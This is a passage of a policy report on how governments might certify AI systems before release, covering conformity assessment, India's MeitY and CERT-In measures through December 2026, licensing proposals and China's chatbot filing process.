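# Government certification of AI safety by a national ministry: design, capacity and conflicts of interest

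## What it means for a state to certify an AI system

A government certifies an AI system when a public authority, or a body under its supervision, checks the system against written requirements and issues a formal statement that the system meets them. Suppose a company in Pune has built a chatbot for hospitals, and that the law bars hospitals from using it until the company can show a certificate. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them to go to the emergency ward, book an appointment or wait. India has no such law as of December 2026, though its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is reportedly considering tests before release.

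Before a company's chatbot can be certified, someone writes down what it must do. A laboratory then runs it through, for example, a thousand written cases and counts the errors. This is testing, which the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), defines as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. The laboratory reports its findings but does not judge whether the chatbot passes. An auditor examines the company's records to see who reads complaints and who approved the last update, and compares the findings with requirements fixed in advance. The certifier reviews the evidence from the test and the audit, decides whether it shows that the chatbot meets the requirements, and if so issues a statement. Only issuing the statement counts as certification, and only when the certifier is independent of the company. The whole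 process, from the first test to the final statement, is called conformity assessment.

The hospital has probably never heard of the laboratory or the certifier, and accreditation gives it a reason to trust them. An accreditation body examines both organizations, but not the chatbot, and attests that they are competent and impartial.

A licence differs from a certificate because it is a legal permission that only the state can grant. ISO notes that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The law in the Pune example combines certificate and licence into what one can call a release certificate, without which nobody may lawfully offer the system to the public. An undecided certifier therefore keeps the product off the market, whereas under a voluntary scheme it would only withhold a certificate.

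### The maker, the buyer and the outsider

The company could also test the chatbot itself and vouch for the result. The standard vocabulary calls this a first-party assessment and the resulting statement a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the company hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. If the hospital's purchasing department runs its own trial, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessment is done by someone who neither made the product nor has an interest in using it.

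A declaration is cheaper and quicker than a certificate, and regulators accept one for many products. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, give the usual conditions: little harm follows if the product fails to conform, penalties deter firms from selling bad products, or someone can remove bad products from the market. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risk from non-compliance among the reasons for third-party testing. The hospital chatbot fails the low-harm condition but largely meets the removal condition, because the company runs the software on its own servers and can turn it off in minutes. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot be fully recalled once copies are in circulation.

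A ministry could fall under any of the three headings in this scheme, depending on what else it does with the product it is judging. ISO counts regulators who enforce consumer-protection law among the bodies that represent users and so make second-party assessments. Its standard for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012), allows a third-party certifier to be a government body, with or without regulatory powers. The vocabulary's first-party examples include investors in a product and its promoters. If the ministry had paid for the model inside the Pune chatbot, it would be hard to call its certificate "third-party".

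### Who checks the checkers

Three international standards govern the bodies in this chain. ISO/IEC 17025 (ISO, 2017) requires laboratories to be competent and impartial, work consistently and produce valid results. ISO/IEC 17065 requires product certifiers to be competent, consistent and impartial, and bars a certifier and the rest of its legal entity from designing, making or distributing the products it certifies or advising its clients on them. ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for accreditation bodies, which must be independent of the certifiers and laboratories they accredit and of those bodies' clients.

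The chain exists in practice. On its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, BSI describes itself as the first certifier that UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited to certify organisations to an AI management standard. In India, STQC, MeitY's testing and certification office, already approves public and private IT laboratories under a scheme built on 17025 and 17011. Its list of test types runs from functional testing to hardware security but has no heading for AI.

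The chain of oversight has to end somewhere, and it ends with the accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies declare their own compliance with 17011, which is a first-party statement. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another, provides some outside control. This arrangement rests on long practice and agreed methods for laboratories that measure electrical current, but for AI, an accreditation body would first have to work out what makes a laboratory competent.

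### Company, system or model

The AI standard BSI certifies to, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023), sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation handles its AI. ISO describes it as a way to manage risk across the organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". An auditor would ask the Pune company whether it assesses risks before each launch and whether anybody acts on the results, but would not need to ask the chatbot about chest pain. The company could pass honestly and still release a chatbot that tells a patient with a heart attack to wait until Monday, yet a buyer can easily take the certification for proof of a safe product.

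European officials have run into the same difficulty. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international work on AI standards tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The EU's AI Act is about harm to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission has concluded that the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act demands, and it has asked Europe's standards bodies for a separate standard. A 42001 certificate is evidence about the company, and it counts for something because a well-run company probably does catch more of its own mistakes.

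A certificate for the product itself can cover the model or the system. The model is the trained AI, which the Pune company probably rents from a larger developer. The system is what the patient uses, which combines the model with the company's instructions, a link to the appointment book and a filter that blocks questions about drug doses. Any of these additions can correct a fault in the model or introduce a new one, so a system certificate is more useful to the hospital. But thousands of systems can use the same model, and a state that insists on certifying each system must carry out thousands of examinations. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the EU's Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

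### The remaining choices

Every certification scheme must define which products it covers. The AI Act reserves its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, those that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The JRC's analysts classify most AI systems as minimal or no risk. Classifying systems by use keeps the workload down, but it works badly for general-purpose chatbots, because a patient who finds the hospital's certified system slow can ask an uncertified chatbot the same question about chest pain.

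A state can require AI systems to be assessed without requiring them to be certified. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight listed high-risk categories assess their own systems through internal control, without a notified body (an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before sale). The state does the assessment itself only when a system that goes through outside assessment is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. A market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body. These rules do not yet bind the makers of stand-alone high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed their main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

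A voluntary scheme can also have force if buyers require certification. The US Energy Star label for efficient appliances is voluntary and relies on independent certifiers, and a hospital could require a similar certification for AI systems in its purchasing contracts without legislation.

Certification can include checks both before and after release. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission does this for devices with a radio transmitter. A private certifier approved by the Commission must certify the device before release. The certifier must later take samples from the supplier or the market, check whether they still conform, and report to the Commission every year.

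The same guide shows how a state can divide the work. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, owns a scheme for products used at work. It sets the policies, recognises private laboratories that satisfy both 17025 and 17065, and audits them, while the laboratories examine the products. A ministry could instead do all of this itself, or contract out the tests and make the certification decision itself. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to charge its client fees, so the firm being examined commonly pays, which gives the certifier a reason to please it.

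With AI, the hardest choice is how long the certificate should last. The standard vocabulary includes surveillance (repeating the checks to keep a certificate valid), temporary suspension and withdrawal. A certificate also has a scope, which names the product, the scheme and the standards applied, with their publication dates. Under 17065 the client must tell the certifier "without delay" about changes that may affect conformity, including modifications to the product. A kettle manufacturer might need to send a letter every few years, when the factory changes a part. The Pune company may rewrite the chatbot's instructions every week, and the upstream developer may replace the whole model whenever it chooses. European law requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the text. Under a strict reading of "substantial",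 the company would have to return to the certifier every month, but under a loose one the hospital would hold a certificate for software that has since been replaced.

### Turning "safe" into requirements

Conformity assessment demonstrates that a product fulfils specified requirements, and ISO defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". A certifier can therefore attest only that a product meets stated requirements, not that it is safe in general.

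Carnahan and Phelps illustrate good practice with a water pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test a sample, and leaves the choice of material to the manufacturer. A design standard would require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which would exclude a better pipe made of steel. In their second example, a standard meant to ensure a coffee pot's electrical safety covers the cord but not the heating element, so a pot can pass without being electrically safe.

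AI law mostly sets requirements in vague terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act requires an "effective" level of human oversight and data with "appropriate" statistical properties, which technical standards must translate into steps a company can follow. The European Commission formally requested such standards in May 2023. By the second half of 2024, JRC analysts were reporting that the work had gone more slowly than participants expected, partly because committees struggled to agree on what each standard should cover. The Commission expected the first standards to be published in 2026. Its request does not cover the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. India is in a similar position. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Handbook on Artificial Intelligence*, Garg writes that the lack of standard evaluation criteria and benchmarks makes the quality and reliability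 of AI systems hard to assess.

The translation is at least possible for the hospital chatbot. A requirement might be that, of 1,000 written cases that doctors have marked as emergencies, the chatbot must send at least 990 to the emergency ward. A laboratory can run that test, though it also needs what ISO calls a decision rule, which settles in advance how to allow for measurement uncertainty when a product scores close to the threshold. But the requirement does not cover patients who mix Marathi and English, or parents who describe a child's symptoms as their own, so it may repeat the mistake of the coffee-pot cord. Whoever writes the requirement must also decide how much harm to accept, because no laboratory can determine whether the threshold should be 990 or 999.

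An electric kettle is easier to certify than the general-purpose model underneath a chatbot. The kettle has one job and a short list of ways to hurt somebody, such as shock, fire and scalding. Engineers can measure each of these risks, and the kettle will behave in a kitchen much as it did on the test bench. Certifiers worry mainly about whether the ten-thousandth kettle off the line matches the sample, and product certification grew up largely to answer that question for mass-produced goods. With software that worry nearly disappears, because copies of a model are identical. But a general-purpose model has no fixed job. It writes poems, explains drug interactions and repairs computer code, and the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. A list of functions to test would never end, so the people writing a standard have to start from the harms they want to prevent and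 guess which requests might cause them, and a pass covers only the requests they thought of.

Europe is also extending its product-safety system to cover fundamental rights. The CE mark, which manufacturers put on goods to show that they meet EU rules, has long been used for product safety, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had used it to attest to respect for fundamental rights before the AI Act. There is no bench test for discrimination comparable to the one for electrical leakage current.

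Governments that want some assurance about AI before these problems are solved have three broad options. The first is a ministry certificate. The ministry judges each covered system itself, and developers may not release one without its approval. In the second, the state writes the requirements and supervises independent certifiers, who examine the systems and issue the certificates. In the third, developers may release their systems without a certificate, and the state relies on voluntary testing and its power to act when a system does harm.

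## India's policy on AI testing, from the 2024 advisory to December 2026

India has not settled on any of these three arrangements. In practice it is closest to the third, because developers can release AI systems there without MeitY's permission. The ministry came close to the first in March 2024, when it told platforms to get government permission for under-tested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. In 2026 its officials began discussing a law.

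### Bodies that could run a scheme

The ministry already has a testing directorate, a cybersecurity agency with a panel of outside auditors, a funding programme for AI and a young safety institute. None of them has a general power to forbid the release of an AI system.

STQC, the testing directorate, is the closest to an ordinary certifier. It runs laboratories and issues certificates, but other authorities decide which products must have them. The agency that runs Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, accepts only fingerprint and iris readers that STQC has certified, and a separate order requires makers of surveillance cameras to have them tested. To require certification for chatbots, the government would need a similar order for AI and a standard for STQC to test against.

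CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, has stronger legal powers. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, India's main statute on computers and the internet, lets it publish guidelines and advisories on security practice, demand information from companies and give them directions. Under the section, disobeying a direction is an offence punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison, but ignoring a guideline is not an offence. In April 2022 CERT-In directed companies to report a long list of security incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them, and to keep their logs for 180 days.

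Much of AI safety lies outside CERT-In's authority. The Pune company has an incident to report if an attacker rewrites its hospital chatbot's instructions, but CERT-In has no obvious role if the chatbot, working as designed, tells a man with a heart attack to wait until Monday. CERT-In also shares responsibility for cybersecurity with other bodies. The Carnegie Endowment lists the National Security Council Secretariat under the Prime Minister's Office, a cybercrime centre under the home ministry and the Defence Cyber Agency. A certificate that covered a model's usefulness to hackers would therefore overlap with the work of offices that MeitY does not control.

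CERT-In also keeps a panel of approved ("empanelled") private auditors. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they are authorised to carry out vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, in which the tester tries to break into a system. A government backgrounder, PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), lists AI-driven scams among the threats that need a coordinated defence, so these firms would get some AI work anyway. The panel is the closest India has come to the second option, private examiners under state supervision. But these firms examine security, and no general rule requires a clean audit before an AI product is released.

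The IndiaAI Mission is a spending programme. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024, six days after the permission advisory, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (10,400 crore) over five years for computing power, datasets, training, start-ups and Indian-built models. It does not regulate anyone, though it could attach safety conditions to the money and computing time it provides.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced it in January 2025. Under its hub-and-spoke plan, a central office coordinates work done by universities, research institutes and other partners, which gives the government access to experts it does not employ. The institute has no statute of its own, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model, and its findings have no legal effect on a release. If Parliament turned it into a certifier, the central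 office would be responsible for decisions based on its partners' work, and some of those partners may have research ties to the companies being examined.

### The permission rule of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent an advisory to intermediaries, the legal term for companies that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering users in India an AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. It also told them to label the output of such models as possibly wrong, and to report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

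The ministry issued the advisory weeks before a general election, in response to an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini had given a week earlier about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, had said the answer violated Indian law.

People who build AI products criticised the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India, and Pratik Desai, whose start-up was developing AI tools for Indian farmers, called it demoralising. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on social media that the permission requirement was for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. The advisory itself did not include that exemption, so start-ups had only the minister's post to rely on.

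The advisory also had a weak legal basis. Under the Information Technology Act, an intermediary is immune from liability for its users' content only if it takes certain precautions, and the ministry presented following the advisory as one of them. The Act gives the government no power to license AI models. A company that released a model without permission would have put its immunity in doubt, but it is unclear which section of the Act it would have broken.

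Even a company willing to comply would not have known how, because the ministry had not defined "under-testing" or published a test, an application procedure or a deadline for its own reply. Every large language model makes errors, so an official could have called any of them unreliable. In the terms of the previous section, the ministry was asking for a licence without a conformity assessment, so officials had no standard for judging a model.

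On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the requirements for permission and a 15-day report but kept the labelling requirement, so a platform could offer an unreliable model as long as it warned users. Opponents of pre-release approval can fairly cite the episode as a sign of how a ministry may behave under political pressure, since MeitY drafted the original rule within days of an embarrassing answer about the head of government. The episode is poor evidence on whether a properly designed certificate would work, because the ministry never set up a procedure for examining a model.

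### Relying on existing law

By late 2025 the ministry's stated policy had moved well away from requiring permission. The foreword to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, calls AI "the engine to power the next generation of public goods". It identifies the concentration of computing power, data and models in the hands of a few global players as the "critical challenge". On that view, India's main concern is having too little AI of its own, and the IndiaAI Mission is the remedy.

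The Guidelines are based on a set of principles. In an official summary from February 2026, PIB lists trust first, as the foundation for all AI development and deployment in India, and "Innovation over Restraint" third. Under the people-first principle, humans should keep meaningful control over AI systems "wherever possible". These principles are too imprecise for a laboratory to test.

According to the Guidelines, India already has statutes for many of the harms people fear. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, and the data protection law covers a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. MeitY proposed a group of officials to coordinate policy and a committee of experts to advise them, and gave the Safety Institute the technical work. It did not propose that any of the three approve products.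 The government's position was that a cross-sector law was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

A company that ignores the Guidelines breaks the law only if its conduct also violates a statute. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, write that India has no comprehensive AI law and that AI frameworks interact with the existing rules on cybersecurity and data protection.

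In the Pune case, the hospital's patients therefore have remedies only after harm occurs. An injured patient could seek compensation under consumer law, and the data protection authority could fine the company if health records leaked. The government can also block an online service under the Information Technology Act, but only on grounds such as national security and public order, and careless advice about chest pain is unlikely to qualify. India's position resembled the third option but was weaker, because that option depends on the state being able to act quickly once a system does harm.

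### The turn towards a law

The ministry's view changed in 2026, and hacking seems to have been a large part of the reason. On 26 April CERT-In issued an advisory called "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". In later guidelines for technology vendors, it warned that attackers were using AI to find exploitable weaknesses, automate reconnaissance and bypass security controls. In July the agency opened an "AI war room". *CERT-In AI War Room* (राज, 2026), a report for the Hindi edition of Business Standard, described its purpose as examining weaknesses in advanced foreign models and strengthening India's own defences. An Indian agency had thus begun to examine frontier models, though for defence and with no say over their release.

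Talk of legislation began in the same months. In late June, *AI कंपनियों के लिए जोखिम ढांचा* (अंशु, 2026) reported that the government was planning a risk framework and a new law for AI companies, and that a bill might reach Parliament within the year. According to the report, the central government wanted the authority to hold someone accountable when an AI tool or service broke the rules, which implicitly admits that existing law did not give it enough.

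Officials then made similar statements in public. In early July Moneycontrol's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच* (2026) quoted the IT secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, as saying that AI needed serious thought and further measures, and reported that work on a law would begin soon. The government had by then tightened its rules on deepfakes and mislabelled content, which are legally binding but govern what people publish and do not require anyone to test a model. Later that month ओझा (2026), in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, reported that the law might set out a broad risk framework for companies launching new AI services in India. The government was also reviewing AI companies' liability and the "safe harbour" immunity on which the 2024 advisory had relied.

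A duty to follow a risk framework could, for example, require the Pune company to write a risk assessment and keep it on file, or to wait for a certificate. It is unclear from the July reports which would apply, and this is the main difference between the three options.

In September, incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) renewed the debate over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing of frontier systems (Business Standard, *AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026).

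On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety "the most important point" and deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI, that India needed a "techno-legal solution" (rules combined with technical safeguards) and that industry would have to take the primary responsibility for the risks. This last remark is at least as consistent with companies assessing themselves as with the ministry assessing them. At a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, EconoTimes reported. In under a year the government had gone from saying that India did not need a general AI law to saying that it did, but Vaishnaw had not committed the government to certification.

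Before the month ended, one sector regulator, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), proposed that telecom companies using AI adopt risk-based policies, obtain approval before use and report serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). TRAI took comments until 27 November. The proposal covers telecom companies' use of AI in their networks and services, so it would not stop a developer from releasing a chatbot to the public. TRAI designed its checks around equipment and failures it knows, which would be harder for a general certifier in MeitY.

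### CERT-In's audit guidelines of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, while the consultation paper was still awaited, CERT-In published guidelines for enterprise AI security audits, the most detailed official text India has on checking AI systems. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), an organisation must classify every AI system, whatever its sector, as low, moderate, high or critical risk.

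The tier depends on how severe a security incident would be, how far the system makes decisions on its own, the sensitivity, scale and exposure of its data, and the chance of reversing the damage or recovering the data. The hospital chatbot would probably fall in one of the upper tiers, because it handles health records and patients may act on its advice before a nurse sees it. But these factors come from a security agency and give a lot of weight to data. A symptom checker that stored no personal details could look fairly harmless on the data factors even if it wrongly told people having heart attacks that they could stay home.

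Business Standard reports that the tier is based on the depth, frequency and independence of the audit, along with the documentation and human oversight involved. It makes more sense the other way round, as in most tiered schemes, where the organisation first classifies the system and the tier then determines how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be.

Audits cover nine domains, whatever the tier. They include:

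- governance and accountability
- the data lifecycle, data quality and privacy
- management of the model's risks
- bias and fairness
- explainability, meaning whether people can understand why the system produced a given output

This goes well beyond the penetration tests that CERT-In's auditors usually perform. A penetration test has a clear result, because the tester either gets in or doesn't, but there is no equally clear standard for deciding whether a system treats Marathi and English speakers fairly.

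CERT-In counts "third-party assurance" among the things effective assurance requires. If independence rises with the tier, a company's own staff will probably be able to examine a low-risk system, while a critical one will need an outside firm, and the existing panel would be the obvious place to find one. The auditors will need records, and companies must be able to trace their training data, configurations, prompts and system changes in a form that others can verify independently "throughout the AI lifecycle". For the Pune company, that means keeping a dated record of each version of the chatbot's instructions. The record would be useful under any of the three options, since an investigator who arrives after an accident needs to know which version the patient was using.

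The guidelines also tell organisations to report all AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, to keep audit logs for 180 days and to synchronise the clocks of all their AI components, so that investigators can reconstruct the order of events.

Under CERT-In's guidelines, a start-up with a system in either of the top two risk tiers must meet the same requirements as a large company, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, the ministry quickly assured start-ups that its rule was not meant for them. One argument for the stricter approach is that a system that misleads patients is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. But the nine-domain audit is a heavier financial burden for start-ups, since a large firm can spread the cost over millions of users.

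Hindustan Times also points out that CERT-In names no legal provision for the guidelines, no effective date and no penalty for not following them. In its general guidelines on cybersecurity audits, CERT-In (2025) included a section on its authority for issuing them, which begins with section 70B. The 2026 guidelines for technology vendors, by contrast, carry the label "guidelines / recommendations".

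The word "must" is therefore binding in some parts of the AI guidelines and advisory in others. The binding directions of 2022 already required six-hour reporting, 180-day logs and synchronised clocks, at least for the incidents and systems they cover. No such order backs the four tiers or the nine-domain audit, so a company that skipped the bias audit would be disregarding official advice. CERT-In could change that by issuing a direction, though a court might ask whether a power over cybersecurity extends to fairness and explainability. Hospitals, banks and government departments could make the audit binding sooner by writing it into their contracts.

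Even if the guidelines were binding, they would not be certification as defined here, because they apply to organisations that run AI systems and do not require an auditor's decision before release. They do contain parts a certification scheme would need, including a way to sort systems by risk and a list of things to examine.

### Testing before release, and a late paper

Reports in mid-November went further than any public statement by officials. On 16 November Akila News (2026), a Gujarati daily, passed on a report that the central government was considering a test as a condition for offering advanced AI models to the public. The most powerful models might get their own regulatory framework, and the banking, stock market and telecoms regulators might set special rules for their sectors. MeitY might publish its consultation paper in December and take comments for about 60 days, and the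 government might take legislation forward in Parliament's Budget session.

This is the strongest sign that India may adopt something like a release certificate, but it is weak evidence. Akila News does not name the officials or documents behind its report, and it adds that everything is still under consideration and that the government has published no final rules. It also does not say who would run the tests. The scheme would be a declaration if developers tested their own models and filed the results, but a ministry certificate if STQC or the Safety Institute ran the tests and could refuse a pass.

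The wording is also ambiguous. The headline uses *suraksha*, which can mean security or safety, and the line beneath it uses *salamati*, which is closer to safety. CERT-In could plausibly organise security tests with its current powers and panel, but testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone make a poison would need new methods and probably a new law.

The consultation paper did not appear within the month that Vaishnaw had promised. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The ministry's explanation is believable, given how fast the models are improving, but it is a bad sign for certification. If two months of progress can delay a paper that contains only questions, a technical standard with pass marks will need revising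 very often.

The delay also leaves less time to prepare a law. The Budget session usually opens at the end of January and runs, with a break, into early April. If MeitY published the paper at the end of December and allowed 60 days for comments, the consultation would close around the end of February. Officials would then have about a month to read the comments, draft a bill and get Cabinet approval before the session ended. They could start drafting earlier, but companies and citizens would then have reason to doubt that their comments could influence the bill.

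As of 6 December 2026, the government has not introduced an AI bill, so there is no official draft proposing certification. In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of Parliament from the governing party, introduced a private member's bill that would create an ethics committee to oversee AI. Such bills almost never pass in India; the last to become law did so in 1970.

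## The case for a ministry certificate before release

In most markets, a careless seller loses customers, and courts make it pay for damage it causes. Supporters of a ministry certificate think both pressures are too weak for powerful AI, as governments long ago decided they were for medicines and aircraft. The same reasoning would justify the pre-release tests that India is reportedly considering.

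*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, contains much of the argument. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so some of the support for licensing came from people in the industry.

### Why the market may fail

Buyers cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is. The Pune hospital can see within a day whether its chatbot books appointments correctly, but it would need thousands of cases to learn that the chatbot misses one heart attack in 500. A company that spends more on safety therefore has trouble proving to customers that its system is safer, and may lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

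Developers know more than their customers do, but they miss things. Anderljung and colleagues point out that specific abilities can improve suddenly as models grow. Users found they could get better answers by telling a model to reason step by step. One user found a string of characters that made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction, years after its release. This also counts against the certificate, because a ministry's testers would miss things too. But the ministry could add a second look by people who do not profit from the launch.

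A general-purpose model can also harm people who took no part in the sale, such as patients whose records leak when a criminal uses it to break into the hospital's systems. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a firm that does not bear it tends to spend too little on preventing it. Patients could sue the developer, but they would struggle to prove that the break-in would have failed without the model, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. This argument is much stronger for hacking and weapons than for bad medical advice, where the injured patient at least knows whom to sue.

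Some harm cannot be undone, so a fine afterwards is a poor remedy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights (trained parameters) of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, and nobody could recall the copies.

The risk of leaks is a reason to regulate the development of a model as well as its release. If thieves stole a model before its developer released it, a release certificate would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also discuss licences for developing a model, which could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts.

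### Why a ministry

All of this supports a check before release, but a private certifier could perform one. Supporters of a ministry have to show that the state can do something a private firm cannot. They point to its legal powers, its access to classified information and its accountability to voters.

A ministry with statutory powers could demand a model's weights, its training data and the results of failed internal tests, whereas a private certifier generally sees only what its client agrees to show. But Parliament could also require developers to open their models to approved private certifiers, so the need for access supports legislation more than it supports certification by a ministry.

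Secret information is harder to share. To judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, testers need to know the grid's weaknesses and what attackers can already do without AI. A good test question about a pathogen may be dangerous to publish. Governments clear some private contractors to handle such material, but they are unlikely to give it to every laboratory that wants to certify models.

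Finally, someone must decide how much risk the public runs, and no laboratory can settle that. A minister who sets the hospital chatbot's pass mark answers to Parliament, and voters can remove the government, whereas the directors of a certification company answer to its owners. This argument depends on voters being able to see what the ministry decided and why, which they cannot do if the tests and reasons are secret. The two strongest reasons for using a ministry therefore conflict.

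### Proposals for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and for audits by independent experts. By 2025 he had changed his position, and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

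Two months after the 2023 hearing, Anderljung and colleagues published a more cautious proposal. They thought a licence was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested large-scale harm and other regulation seemed inadequate. They did not think the models then on the market met that condition. They suggested a training threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a rough way to identify models that might. They left open which agency should issue licences, and warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules and that regulation could entrench large firms.

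In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that they introduced it because the risks of new AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would apply to the Pune company only if the company substantially modified a model of that size, but it could apply to the developer whose model the company rents.

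Under the bill, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties, and publishing the weights would count as deployment. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and give each developer a formal report.

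The senators' bill would make testing compulsory, but it sets no pass mark and, in effect, requires no certificate. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving a terrible report. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including certification procedures and licensing requirements, based on the test results. Testing before setting a threshold makes sense if nobody yet knows where to set it, but it leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which tracks the bill, lists the latest action as referral to committee on the day the bill was introduced.

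Indian supporters of binding rules have been less specific. In a July 2026 interview, IT secretary S. Krishnan said that AI platforms must follow "safeguards and guardrails" but that regulation should not stifle innovation. He noted that even the United States was now regulating access to certain frontier models, but he did not propose a certificate (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). In September, *The door is open* (Hindustan Times, 2026) urged the government to shape AI safety through legislation.

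### How China approves a chatbot

China already runs a large scheme of this kind. Companies need the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, to accept a filing before they can offer most generative AI services to the public. The 2023 rules apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public.

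The procedure grew out of a much lighter one. Since 2022, companies that recommend videos or news by algorithm have had to register within ten working days of launch. The 2023 rules for generative AI refer to the same registration, but officials added a tougher review before launch. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Bit Wise found that some of the lawyers contradicted one another and that the procedure kept changing.

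A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is for the public, it then prepares a second, larger filing. This includes a report on its own safety assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model.

The company submits these documents to the CAC office in its province, along with test accounts so officials can try the model before its public release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies for this testing. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials try it again, sometimes over several rounds. The local office then forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

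Scholars disagree about whether China's filing process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, says firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it closer to licensing, because officials withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. Sheehan's description fits Bit Wise's interviews better. An accepted filing works as a release certificate, even though Chinese law does not call it one.

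A product built on another developer's approved model goes through a simpler process. If the Pune company launched its chatbot in Shanghai and only called such a model over the internet, it could register with the local office. It would have to display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. This saves officials from re-examining the same model thousands of times, but they also scrutinize the company's own instructions and filters less, and many of a medical chatbot's faults would arise there.

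### The test and its pass marks

Developers prepare their assessments using a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally recommended, not mandatory, but companies that want approval have good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies.

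The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

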